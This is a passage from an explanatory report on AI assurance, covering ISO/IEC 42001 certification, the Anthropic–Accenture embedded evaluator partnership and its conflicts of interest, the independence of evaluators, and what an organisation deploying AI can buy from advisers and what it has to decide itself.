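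In November 2025 the Australian government published a plan for AI in its public service, which included clearer expectations of how outside suppliers use AI. This should make consultants more likely to disclose that they used AI, but disclosure would not have corrected any of the references. The same month, journalists in Canada found false citations in a health-staffing plan for which the province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte Canada stood by the recommendations and said that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. Two reports are too few to estimate how often consultants make such errors, but in both cases people outside the contract found the errors after the client had accepted the work.

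### What a certificate attests

A client can't repeat all of an adviser's work, so it may look for a certificate instead. The main international certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. The standard describes a management system for AI, which is close to what this report calls a responsible-AI programme: policies, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

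ISO writes the standard but does not certify anyone. The organisation hires a certification body, whose auditors read the organisation's documents, interview staff and check samples of records. If the auditors are satisfied, the body issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

The certificate attests that the organisation's management system met the standard within a stated scope, not that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe. The scope can be narrow. A consultancy with 5,000 employees could get only the 50-person unit that builds its AI tools certified, and a client might not notice that the certificate doesn't cover the people writing its report.

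Anthropic received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Seven months later, the three faults described earlier began to degrade some of Claude's answers. The standard requires a process for finding and correcting faults, but it doesn't require that there be none, so these faults don't show that the auditors made a mistake. A hospital that took the certificate as a guarantee of the quality of Claude's answers would have misunderstood it.

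Certifiers vary as well. An auditor who knows information security but has never tested a model may check that a bias assessment exists without noticing that it used the wrong comparison. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how they calculate the length of an audit. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it. The standard builds on an older one for all certifiers of management systems, which forbids them to design a client's system and then certify it. But clients still choose and pay their certifiers, so a certifier known to be strict may lose business.

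The UK government addressed the quality of assurance firms in its September 2025 plan for third-party AI assurance. It considered certifying professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting firms. Because the field was still immature, it chose to start with a group of interested organisations that would write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assurers need, and work out what information assurers should be able to see. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

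The work on access to information may be the most useful part of the plan. AstraZeneca's auditors, for example, could not find out how one purchased system had been trained, and more skill or better ethics would not have got them that information. The plan's weakness is that it is voluntary, so an assurer with low standards can ignore the code, and a client that only wants a favourable report may prefer that assurer.

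### Accenture inside Anthropic

Anthropic has offered some outside evaluators much better access. On 18 September 2026 it announced that Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work of red-teaming the models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year, which is roughly equal to the UK's £11 million fund every two weeks.

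The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, which lets them watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. Outsiders learned of the GPT-4o testers' doubts only from OpenAI's second account, after the update had failed. An embedded evaluator might have heard about them before the launch. Such an evaluator could also check whether a company had kept a promise that leaves no public trace, such as running quality tests continuously.

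Accenture can hire more people for this work than a small non-profit can. *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. Someone who has seen a clerk rely too heavily on a chatbot may think of tests that a laboratory researcher would not.

That knowledge comes from a business that depends partly on Claude. Besides training 30,000 people on the model, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each of the 30,000 brought in $100,000 of Claude-related work a year, the total would be $3 billion. If a damaging evaluation led clients to cancel a tenth of that work, Accenture would lose $300 million. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it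 would come to only $200 million a year. In this example, Accenture would lose more from its clients' reaction to a bad result than from losing the evaluation contract.

Accountants have faced this kind of conflict. In 2000 the audit firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Nobody can show that Andersen would have been stricter without the other fees, but after Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress considered the risk serious enough to bar auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

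On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked for a similar rule for AI. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets five conditions. The first is that evaluators should be meaningfully independent and, in particular, have no "other significant commercial business" with the company. Accenture appears to fail this condition because of its trade in Claude. The other four are that a company should use several evaluators with different expertise, let them publish their methods and findings, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as its own highly privileged staff.

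Anthropic's own criteria are looser on this point. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with nearly $70 billion in annual revenue, could survive losing Anthropic's business, but people inside a large firm can still feel pressure when the firm as a whole is secure. The managers of the business group that sells Claude would be unlikely to welcome a critical report from their colleagues at Faculty.

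Accenture also has reasons to be honest. It is spending its own money on evaluation and will probably want to sell the service to other AI companies and to governments, which would have little use for an evaluator known to be lenient. If it approved a model that later caused serious harm, many of its clients would be among the victims. But a lenient evaluation can look sound for years before it damages Accenture's reputation, while Accenture may lose business within weeks of a critical one. Investors liked the agreement. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading.

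#### Whether other evaluators are more independent

Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio, neither of which is a consultancy that sells Claude. Using several evaluators is safer than using one, because a lenient report is easier to spot when another evaluator has found a problem in the same model.

Non-profits also have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter, share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. For example, one member's chief executive used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman (2026) finds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's independence standard checks evaluators' employment but overlooks past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't remove evaluators'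 fear of losing future access if they write a harsh report.

Some of these ties are hard to avoid, because people who know how to test the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them. Banning all past connections would leave few qualified evaluators, but evaluators could be barred from negotiating for a job with the company during the evaluation. That rule would exclude hardly anyone and would deal with one of the clearest conflicts.

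Access also depends on the developer's goodwill. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the October assessment of its AI research had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Without that evidence, readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it differently.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but objects that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI made that promise voluntarily and was free to start with less.

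Anthropic acknowledges several of these problems. It says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic would also prefer the evaluators' funding to come from a pooled fund or from government. If five developers each paid $200 million a year into a common fund, and an independent board chose the evaluators, no developer could punish a critical evaluator by ending its contract. Developers could still refuse to give evaluators access, so the fund would also need access rules, and probably a law to enforce them.

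Even an excellent evaluation of Claude would not show whether the physician network's billing tool works, because the tool also depends on the network's instructions, records and staff.

### What a deployer can buy

Organisations can buy most of the skills this work requires, but not the decisions, because an adviser doesn't answer to the patients, customers or job applicants those decisions affect.

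| Work | What an outside firm can supply | What the deployer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing uses | A list of tasks that AI could do, with likely costs and savings | Whether to use AI for any of them |
| Testing on local cases | A test plan, statistics and people to review cases | What counts as an error, and how many are acceptable |
| Limiting an agent | Separate environments, narrow permissions and logs | Which actions always need a person's approval |
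| Monitoring | Samples, dashboards and alerts | Who responds, and how quickly |
| Legal compliance | An interpretation of the law, or an audit | What to tell the people affected, and which risks to accept |
| Incidents | Investigators and repairs | When to stop the system, and how to put things right |

An adviser can recommend an answer to any question in the last column, and a small organisation will often follow the recommendation. But someone on the organisation's staff has to understand the answer well enough to reject it. The clinic manager who accepts a 2% rate of wrong billing codes should know that this affects 20 patients a day and should know who will correct their bills.

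The deployer should also avoid paying one firm both to build a system and to judge whether it works. Ode's engineers should test what they build, but they have an interest in the result. If the physician network pays $500,000 for its billing tool, it might pay another firm $25,000 to check 1,000 codes against the patients' records, adding 5% to the cost. A network that can't afford this could share the cost with others that use a similar tool, or ask its own coding staff to check a sample without seeing the tool's answers first.

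Before signing a contract, the deployer can ask advisers which AI companies they have invested in, have alliances with or receive payments from, and whether they will use AI in their own work. The contract can give the deployer the test cases, results, logs and instructions that the engineers wrote for the model. Without these, the deployer would have to hire the same firm again each time Claude changed, and a second firm could not check the first firm's work.

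It also needs to plan for the day the engineers leave. One useful test is to have the deployer's staff run the system without help for two weeks while the engineers are still under contract. The staff should change an instruction, investigate a wrong answer and switch the system off. If they can't, the engineers still have time to teach them.
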